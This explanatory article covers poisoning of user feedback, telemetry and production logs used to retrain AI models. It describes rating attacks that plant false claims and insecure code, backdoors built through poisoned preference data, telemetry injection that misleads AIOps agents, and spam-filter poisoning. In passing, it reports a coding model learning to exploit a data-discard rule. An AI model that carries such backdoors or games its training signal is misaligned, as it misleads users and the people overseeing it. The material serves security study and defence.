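# Poisoning of Telemetry and User Feedback in Deployed AI Models, and the Separation of Production Logs from Retraining Data

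## How production data becomes training data

Many developers of AI models train later versions on records of how people use their products. *Production logs* are a deployed system's records of its inputs, its outputs and its users' reactions. *Telemetry* is the part of these logs that software collects automatically, such as clicks, accepted edits, errors and network measurements. A user's reaction may be explicit, like a thumbs-up, or implicit, like keeping an edit. It becomes a *feedback signal* when the developer turns it into a label or score for training. *Retraining data* are the records the developer uses to train the next version. This process forms a *feedback loop* because a model's outputs affect the records used to train its successor.

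*Poisoning* means adding or altering records so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. *Feedback poisoning* is poisoning done through ordinary use of a deployed system, such as entering text and rating responses. It can create a *backdoor*, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, when it does what the attacker planned. Records can also make a model worse without an attacker. *Drift* is any change over time in the data a model receives or in the model's behaviour, as when programmers adopt a new language or a chatbot grows more flattering because people rate flattery well.

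Accounts differ on how commonly companies train models on data from live use. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a study of attacks on feedback training, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write that language-model providers often rely on feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically update their models on it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) write that developers typically discard what could be learned from users' conversations. Both accounts can be true if companies train on users' ratings but not on their replies.

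Fast retraining loops are rarer than slow ones. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has said that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. At the time, Cursor was releasing new versions of Tab, its autocomplete model, throughout the day. Tab handled over 400 million requests daily, and each suggestion that a programmer accepted or rejected could feed the next round of training. In September 2025, Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate.

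### One interaction, from answer to release

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The site Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post to March 2026. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training shifts the model towards behaviour that scores well.

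Suppose a programmer asks Cursor's Composer model to fix a bug. The model reads some files, runs a command or two and proposes an edit. The programmer may keep the edit, delete it, or reply that the bug is still there. The programmer's editor records this reaction and sends it to Cursor's data pipelines. Most sessions are short, so the reaction usually arrives within an hour of the suggestion.

Cursor does not publish the formula that turns such reactions into rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes that team's version of this step in far more detail. The team took records of senior engineers at the company working with a coding assistant, and used a second language model as a judge. For each round (one user message and the assistant's complete response), the judge marked the user's later reaction as positive, neutral or negative and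 had to cite the user's words as evidence. It also marked whether the reaction was fair, since people sometimes reject a response that did exactly what they asked. The judge was instructed to choose neutral when in doubt.

The resulting set holds 125,528 sessions and 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening rounds, in which the user only describes the task, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next request without praising the result. The set has fewer than 19,000 positive labels, so a given number of false approvals would make up a far larger share of the positive labels than the same number of false neutral labels would of the neutral ones.

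The developer next selects which labelled records enter the retraining data, and the obvious rule, to throw out whatever users disliked, turned out to be a poor one. When the Qwen Team ignored every passage with a negative label, the model's average score on three tests of software repair fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those passages slightly less weight, 0.8 instead of 1, raised it to 44.4%. Rejected work evidently still holds a good deal that a model can use. (Cursor had its own trouble with a rule for discarding examples, which Composer learned to exploit.)

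Then the developer retrains. In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to reproduce example responses. Ideally these are good ones: *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which annotators supply high-quality demonstrations. *Preference tuning* uses judgements instead of demonstrations, and makes a language model more likely to give responses people rated well and less likely to give those rated badly. Some methods need a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Others make do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. The common quantity in both kinds is

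$$r=\log p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the model gave this response before the update and $p_{\text{new}}$ the probability that the model in training gives it. If $r$ is above zero, the response has become more likely than it was. Training pushes the number up for responses that people approved and down for those they rejected. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the approval was honest.

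Cursor's cycle uses rewards. It starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from interactions with the current version. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and updates them. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check the updated model for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version, and its outputs start to fill the logs for the next cycle.

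The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release an improved checkpoint (a saved version of the model) several times a day. Jackson and colleagues keep the cycle short so that the data comes from the same model they are training, or nearly the same one. Feedback on an older version's behaviour is harder to learn from and raises the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data gives a noisy signal, so training needs large batches. At this speed and volume, people can read only a small fraction of the records before release, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

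Cursor measured the loop's effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one. The share of the model's edits that persisted in the codebase rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also user reactions, the same kind of evidence Cursor uses to build its rewards. They show that the loop changed those reactions as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the code improved, though programmers presumably have some reason to keep an edit.

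### Why developers want live data

Coding is one of the easier fields in which to train a model without real users, because a developer can copy a repository, set the model a task in the copy and run the tests. Jackson and colleagues still find a mismatch between this simulated setting and actual use. They think the greatest difficulty is simulating the user, which is much harder than simulating a computer. Another model can play the user, but it may explain itself too clearly or tolerate mistakes that would infuriate a real programmer. Live data remove this source of error, but simulation remains useful. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits a later version's improvement partly to more complex simulated environments.

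The Qwen Team had a further reason to train directly on labels drawn from its engineers' reactions. A *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how people would judge a response, can score as many responses as needed, but it reduces very varied intentions to one fixed approximation, and the main model gets better at exploiting the gaps as it grows stronger. Compared with plain supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning on the engineers' labels raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. These gains are large, but the labels came from senior professionals inside the company, who had good reason to want a better assistant. *Users as Annotators* points out that members of the public have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently, so careful feedback is hard to tell from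 careless clicking.

Other researchers want to dispense with labels and learn from the conversation itself. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and answers that he had said yes or no only. Their method has the model calculate the probability of each token $y_i$ in its original response twice, once as before and once with the user's follow-up message $o$ in view:

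$$A_i=\log p_{\text{with}}(y_i)-\log p_{\text{without}}(y_i).$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the token's probability when the model is shown $o$, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is its probability when the model is not. Both are conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before $y_i$. In the example, the superfluous words become less likely once the complaint is visible, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes them rarer. The researchers applied this to about 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 exchanges with a follow-up. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. When the researchers used a random, unfiltered sample of conversations instead, the gains were smaller and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

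Users' reactions are much more useful for training here than the logged responses. When the same researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B on only the assistant's side of those conversations, its AlpacaEval score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written many of the responses. But because the method relies so heavily on what users say next, it is vulnerable to users who say false things, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

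Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, ran a complete loop at Microsoft Research in which a model writes down lessons from its own experience, trains on them, and then gathers more experience. Its success rate rose over successive rounds. However, they tested it on two text games, where feedback, such as a message that the player has walked into a wall, is always accurate.

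Even sincere feedback may deserve only a narrow effect on the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and lets only some of them change the model's default behaviour. A factual correction can change it, but a request for a kitchen analogy applies only to some tasks, and an unrelated request for a poem provides no information about the earlier response. *UPSHIFT* (2026) goes further by leaving the shared weights unchanged and steering the model for each user with a separate adjustment computed from that user's own conversations. With this design, one user's false feedback has no obvious way to affect other users.

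### What an attacker controls

How much an attacker can do with pooled feedback depends on which parts of a record they can set. Hillel and colleagues write a record as a triple of the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the feedback $f$. An ordinary user chooses $x$ and $f$, but $y$ always comes from the model. In Composer's case, the user decides what to ask, whether to keep the edit and what to write afterwards.

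This limit is one reason many people have regarded training on user feedback as low-risk. It does hinder attackers, who must get the model to produce the unwanted text some of the time before they can reward it. Hillel and colleagues found that prompts alone can make the model produce such text.

A group with many accounts has no more power over any single record than one user has, but it can submit more feedback and spread it across accounts. A cap on feedback per account will stop a single busy attacker but do little against two hundred accounts that each stay below it. Developers have also relied on feedback from honest users to outweigh malicious feedback. Hillel and colleagues cite recent evidence against this, which suggests that whether poisoning succeeds depends on the absolute number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. If that also holds for feedback, having many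 honest users does not by itself make a service safe.

Anyone with write access to the logs or the labelling pipeline, whether an insider or an intruder, can set all three parts of the triple and pair any prompt with any response. Much of the earlier research on poisoning assumed such an attacker, and Hillel and colleagues use direct writing as an upper bound for comparison with what an ordinary user can do. A compromised client gives an attacker more control than an ordinary user has but less than write access gives. Cursor's feedback signals begin in software on the programmer's machine, and a tampered copy could in principle report that the programmer kept edits that never existed. Whether it could also forge the response would depend on whether the server keeps its own copy of what the model generated.

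### False telemetry that acts at once

Poisoned records do not change a model until someone trains it on them. The new weights then carry the effect to every user of that version, and deleting the records does not remove it. False telemetry can also do damage without retraining if an AI system reads the logs to decide what to do.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker can use telemetry to mislead AI tools that run computer systems. These tools, known as AIOps (AI for IT operations), increasingly rely on language-model agents that investigate a fault and then propose or carry out a repair. The agents work from event logs, measurements such as processor load, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next. The attacker in the study has no privileged access or inside knowledge and needs only a public interface, such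 as a website, whose inputs reach the telemetry. Failed requests leave error records, which can contain text the attacker supplied. If that text offers a plausible but wrong explanation of a fault, along with a remedy, the agent may treat it as evidence and, for example, replace a program with an older version that has a known security hole. The attack does not change the agent's weights.

A reader of Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) objected that telemetry is usually normalised in some way before use, and wanted to see tests on commercial platforms. The objection has some force, and Pasquini and colleagues assume a defender who is unaware of the attack. But normalising the format of the logs would not help much, because the false entries are well formed. Their proposed defence sanitises the parts of telemetry that outsiders could have written,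 on the grounds that legitimate repairs seldom depend on user-supplied text. It reliably blocked the attacks in their tests.

One kind of harm can also lead to the other. An operator who stores the agent's investigations and later trains on them may include the repair the agent was misled into making as an example of good work, particularly if the original fault has since gone away by itself.

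## How poisoned ratings change a language model

A user who wants to plant a false claim in a chatbot by rating its answers must first get the chatbot to make the claim. Few models will say unprompted that, for example, an unheard-of animal lives in the African jungle, so Hillel and colleagues use a prompt that gives the model two answers, a sensible one and the one the attacker wants, and tells it to pick one at random. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the wanted answer and a thumbs-down when it picks the sensible one. The developer later trains on these ratings along with those from other users.

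After training on these ratings, the model gives the planted answer more often even to people who ask the question plainly, without telling the model to choose at random. Hillel and colleagues strengthen the effect by adding the plain question to the end of the random-choice prompt, so that the planted answer directly follows the question in the training record.

Models comply with such prompts fairly reliably. GPT-5 gave the wanted answer 43% of the time. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time, though Zephyr sometimes added extra text around it. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check this first step and did not train it. Still, the result suggests that better instruction-following does not make the step harder, since a more obedient model comes closer to the even split the prompt asks for.

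### What the training rewards

Hillel and colleagues tested two methods of preference tuning. Both use the quantity $r$ introduced earlier, the change in a response's log-probability since the update began, written here as $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed the first method for single ratings such as a thumbs-up. (The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it.) In the form used in the attack experiments, training makes this average as small as possible:

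$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all training records, and $f$ is the rating, $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Hillel and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how soon the effect of a record levels off. The reference point $z_0(x)$ is the average of $r$ over the responses the new model would give to $x$, so it measures how far the model has moved from the old one on that prompt. Developers estimate it only roughly. The loss falls when the $r$ of an approved response rises above the reference point, or when the $r$ of a rejected response falls below it.

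Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the user preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Here $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the new model to the old one, and the remaining symbols mean the same as before. Each update makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with a stronger push on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

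The full version of KTO also has separate weights for approvals and rejections. Both are 1 by default, but Ethayarajh and colleagues advise developers to change them when one kind of rating is scarce. With one approval for every ten rejections, they would weight each approval 10 to 15 times as heavily as a rejection. Approvals are often scarce in real use. The Qwen Team's judge, for example, found nearly six negative reactions from engineers for every positive one. A developer who gives scarce approvals more weight will do so for false approvals as well as honest ones.

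### Why an even chance suits the attacker

A simplified case shows why the attacker asks for a random choice. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the attacker's prompt. It gives the wanted answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. Training adjusts the log-odds $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the attacker rewards the wanted answer, the push on $s$ is proportional to the slope of $\log p$, which is $1-p$. But the attacker can reward that answer only when it appears, which happens with probability $p$. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to

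$$p\times(1-p).$$

The push, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at both $p=0.01$ and $p=0.99$. At 0.01, each reward has nearly its full effect, but the attacker sees the wanted answer only about once in a hundred attempts. The attacker can reward almost every attempt at 0.99, but each reward changes very little because the answer's probability is already close to 1. A thumbs-down for the other answer adds another $p(1-p)$, which doubles the push without changing the best value of $p$ for the attacker.

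DPO leads to the same expression for a different reason. A user who sees two responses can prefer the wanted one only if the two differ, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. For such a pair, the size of the first update does not depend on $p$.

The illustration covers only the first step of training and treats the model as if it had a single adjustable number. It also counts attempts, whereas the developer trains on records. A patient attacker could accept a low $p$, ask thousands of times and submit only the successes, each of which would change the model strongly. Asking for a random choice avoids this work, because it immediately raises the chance of a claim the model would almost never make to roughly even odds.

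Before training starts, the new model is identical to the old one, so $r$ is exactly zero for every response to every prompt. Hillel and colleagues explain their choice of prompts partly by saying that $r$ is near zero for them, but this does not set those prompts apart from any others. Good attack prompts differ from bad ones in the probability of the wanted answer.

KTO's built-in down-weighting of unusual records does little against this attack. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a record's influence approaches zero as its $r$ moves very far from the reference point in either direction. They see this as partly useful, since an approved response that the model keeps making less likely may be mislabeled. But an answer that starts at probability one half can at most double in probability, so its $r$ cannot exceed 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the down-weighting is then negligible, and the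 attacker's approvals keep almost all their influence throughout.

### What the attack achieved

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Each training set held 2,000 rated responses, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. In the first experiment, they planted the claim that an invented animal called a wag exists. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions, without the random-choice instructions, in which only one of the two answers treated the animal as real.

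On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attack prompt also contained the plain question. Writing records directly into the training set raised the figure to 97%, and to 93% for open-ended answers. An ordinary user's more effective attack therefore had about two-thirds the effect of full write access on the multiple-choice questions.

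In the second experiment, the researchers planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Zephyr chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack, since a small model often guesses on such questions, and 80.7% of the time after it. The researchers then varied the number of clean records, and with 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time.

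In the third experiment, the attacker taught the model an insecure programming habit. When the model wrote code to fetch data from a cryptocurrency exchange, the attacker rewarded versions that didn't check the website's security certificate. Without this check, someone on the network can impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. The trained model preferred the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60% of open-ended answers. This result is the most worrying because the test resembles what programmers actually ask for, and the code runs normally, so the programmer has little reason to check it.

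The attacks barely changed the models' general abilities. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, the model scored 63.2% before training and about 60% after the user-level attack on the invented animal. After the attack with false financial news, its score rose by about two points. A developer who checked only such scores would probably release the poisoned model.

### Where the attack was weak

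The invented animal and the false news hardly ever turned up when the researchers asked open questions. With every combination they tried, from 1,000 to 5,000 training records and 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. A large service would very likely notice an attacker who supplied half of its feedback, so this result shows little about real attacks except that they would struggle.

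Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to introduce a new concept that contradicts its existing knowledge. Real programmers sometimes switch off certificate checks as a shortcut, so the model's training data presumably contained many examples, whereas nobody had written about wags, an invented animal. If they are right, attackers should have the most success with habits, slants and careless defaults, which are also harder to prove false than claims about an invented animal.

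Part of the gap may come from differences in training rather than the form of the question. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a fifth of its value in the multiple-choice tests because the model otherwise risked collapsing. They also went through the data three times instead of once.

The effect was much smaller with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report poisoned choices of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept because the same data gave 51% and 65% under KTO. They also don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the untrained model. They can fairly claim that the attack is not confined to KTO, but it seems weaker with DPO. The reason is not obvious, since DPO gives the most weight to the pairs a model still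 gets wrong.

The experiments also used a simulated service. A script combined the attack prompts with responses and assigned ratings by a fixed rule. The separate test of how often models comply makes these records plausible, but nobody had to open accounts, submit the ratings or get them past a company's filters. All 200 records promoted the same kind of claim in very similar words, so a duplicate filter might catch them. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine, and they contacted major providers before publishing.

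### Earlier attacks with more access, and one with less

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the data for a reward model to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In their sample outputs, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with 5% of the data poisoned agrees to supply a senator's home address when the trigger is present, but does not give one.

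Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who reverses selected rankings. Their attack, RankPoison, can make a model write longer answers, which take more computation to produce. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) adds whole poisoned comparisons to the training set. *PoisonBench* (2024) is a standard test for such attacks that scatters poisoned comparisons through two public preference datasets. Its trigger is a short everyday question at the end of the user's message, which would look unremarkable to anyone reading the logs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can reverse labels in a fixed dataset but cannot add new comparisons.

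All these attackers either are annotators or can change the dataset. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attackers only send prompts and cannot rate responses. The company then uses these prompts in reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores each response. The attack requires prompts that lead the model to write toxic text that the reward model still scores highly. The researchers either selected such prompts from existing ones or added an optimised opening that steered the model towards toxic text. Each prompt also contained a chosen trigger word, such as a politician's name, so that training linked the word with toxic language.

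Ten malicious users supplied 1% of the prompts. When the trigger word appeared, the toxicity score of the finished model's answers was between 26.5% and 226.9% higher, depending on the model and the setting. Without the word, toxicity stayed low. These are relative increases, so the larger ones may start from a very low score. The study tested four models with at most 7 billion parameters, which is too little evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks are potentially inevitable wherever companies train on users' prompts. But it shows that removing the rating buttons would not make training on user data safe if a flawed reward model replaced them.

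*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training uses no outside preference labels when a fixed rule scores the model's attempts, for instance by checking the answer to a sum. Such training has no user ratings to poison. Cursor trains Composer on programmers' reactions, so that training lacks this protection. A rule also cannot easily decide whether an explanation was helpful, which is one of the things developers collect ratings for.

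### Number or share of poisoned records

The strongest evidence that honest users may fail to dilute malicious ratings comes from pretraining rather than training on ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

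The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found much the same in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to what a developer does with production logs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. A curve fitted to these experiments implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, though the researchers warn that other curves would fit the data too.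 When they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tested.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and their attacker writes both the prompt and the response. Someone who can only rate has less influence, since each rating only makes one of the model's own answers somewhat more or less likely. The direct evidence on poisoned feedback therefore comes from the experiment with false financial news, in which 100 poisoned records kept most of their effect among 10,000 clean ones. This is consistent with Souly's results, but the experiment covered one subject and one small model, and the poisoned share never fell below about 1%. In a service with a million ratings, the same 100 records would make up 0.01%, and nobody has published a test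 at that share.

How well honest ratings dilute poisoned ones may depend on what the honest ratings are about. Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned records all push the model in the same direction, while clean records on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so cancel very little of the poison's effect. Souly's triggers are an extreme case, because no clean document contains the trigger phrase and so none can counteract it. If this is right, a few hundred honest ratings of answers about the stock market might counter a lie about it, while ten thousand honest ratings of recipes would not. The clean records in the Hillel experiments came from a general collection, so the experiments did not test a planted claim against many honest users rating answers to the same question. In a real service, popular subjects attract many honest ratings and obscure ones almost none, so an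 attacker would face less opposition when smearing a little-known company than when trying to change what a model says about the moon landings.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the developer's learning rate. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The Hillel experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001 for their multiple-choice tests, twenty times the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. At a lower rate, an attacker would presumably need more poisoned records than those experiments used to change the model as much.

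The order of the data also matters. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the training. When all of them came first, later clean examples eventually removed the backdoor almost completely. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, as few as 50 to 100 examples aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour also weakened it a great deal. A planted claim may therefore fade over later rounds of honest feedback unless the attacker keeps renewing it. But if a company releases several versions a day, users will encounter the affected version before later training has weakened the effect.

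Larger models may be easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. An attack that works on a 7-billion-parameter model might therefore also work on a commercial one. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed preference dataset may need a large number of them. On balance, a low share of poisoned records is poor evidence that a model is safe. No study has yet estimated how many false ratings it would take to change a commercial chatbot, and Souly's figure of 250 is not such an estimate.

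### Attacks on public chatbots

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone using ratings to plant a behaviour in a public chatbot. The researchers poisoned models they were training or fine-tuning themselves. The nearest real case dates from 2025, when, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get past its safety rules. Pliny wrote the poisoned text himself, so the case is much closer to Souly's experiments than to an attack through ratings.

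A successful attack through ratings would be hard for outsiders to recognise. The planted answer would appear mainly on the subject the attacker chose, where it might pass for an ordinary mistake, and only the company would have the ratings that could explain it. Sincere ratings can also cause unwanted behaviour in chatbots, so a strange new behaviour does not by itself indicate an attack. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

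## How poisoned activity records change filters and detectors

Spammers have repeatedly tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as not spam. He worked on fighting abuse at Google, so his account is better evidence of real attacks than the laboratory studies of chatbot ratings. But he doesn't give the number of false reports or their effect on the filter.

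Spam filters and many other security systems learn from live activity how to separate harmless from harmful, and attackers want their own activity to be classed as harmless. One method is *label flipping*, in which false reports attach the wrong label to a record. Another is to shift the *baseline*, the system's picture of normal activity, by feeding it records that each look acceptable. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, also lists biased sampling, which causes the model to give too little weight to rare but critical signs of an attack.

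### False reports and missing ones

Gmail's early design shows why an attacker would fake user feedback. *The War Against Spam*, a Google paper from around 2007 by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a system that counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet domain, and used the counts to compute a reputation score for that source. The counts came partly from automatic classification and partly from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail immediately labelled mail from sources with very low reputations as spam. The system that learned new filtering rules also relied heavily on users' clicks.

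A spammer with many accounts can send a campaign to them and have each one click "Not Spam". Only honest clicks about the same mail offset these, and most people never click. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people and one in a thousand reports it as spam. Two thousand false clicks would then outnumber the honest ones two to one, though they concern only 0.2% of the mail. Google does not publish how it weighs clicks, and it presumably trusts some accounts more than others. Still, two thousand accounts would not have been hard to get. Taylor and colleagues write that spammers were already creating accounts by the thousand and getting other people to solve the puzzles meant to stop them.

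Missing reports can do similar damage even when no reports are false. Users correct only the filter's mistakes, so the developer has to decide how to label mail that users left alone. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the developer treats unreported inbox mail as legitimate, most copies of that spam enter training with the wrong label. Taylor and colleagues consider it worse when legitimate mail is labeled as spam, because many people rarely look in their spam folder and so never move legitimate mail out of it. Their rules of thumb for choosing training messages reduced the problem but did not solve it.

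Some companies label training data with another automated system instead of user feedback. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes an anti-spam model trained on message headers that an anti-spam engine has labeled. Users' false clicks then don't directly affect the labels. But when a spammer fools the engine, the new model receives a wrong label and may learn to miss the same mail.

Attackers also use reports to get honest people penalised, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, a group of users on the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to hurt the CNN app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google against a competitor. A filter that learns from complaints can be abused in the same way, because enough false complaints about a company's newsletters could teach it to block those newsletters.

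### Correctly labelled mail that still misleads

An attacker can also make a filter block legitimate mail without causing any email to be mislabelled. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates this attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. In the paper's scenario, an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker sends emails full of words that legitimate messages use. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

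SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). The raw score is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. Take a training set with 5,000 emails of each kind, and add 100 attack emails that contain all three of the words below. (The counts are invented for illustration.)

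| Word | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| "tender" | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| a small supplier's name | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The filter classifies a new email by combining the scores of up to 150 words, ignoring any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. After the attack, "tender" therefore no longer counts in an email's favour, and the supplier's name counts heavily against it. SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, but this has less effect once a word has appeared in a hundred emails. The common word's score hardly changes because thousands of legitimate emails already contain it.

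Nelson and colleagues tested an indiscriminate version of the attack, in which each email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers note that these emails were about 1% of the messages but far more than 1% of the text. At 204 emails, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

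The focused attack targets one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and does not require such bulk. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain, including company and product names. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target emails. In another test, the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word and sent 100 emails to an inbox of 5,000, and the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Each test used only 20 target emails, so these percentages are rough.

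Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds from the poisoned data, reasoning that the attack raises every score but leaves the order intact. With the new thresholds, the filter never classed legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox. A modern filter would probably be harder to disrupt than SpamBayes, which relies on word counts alone. Bursztein reports that Gmail, for example, combines a reputation system with several classifiers.

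### Raising the baseline week by week

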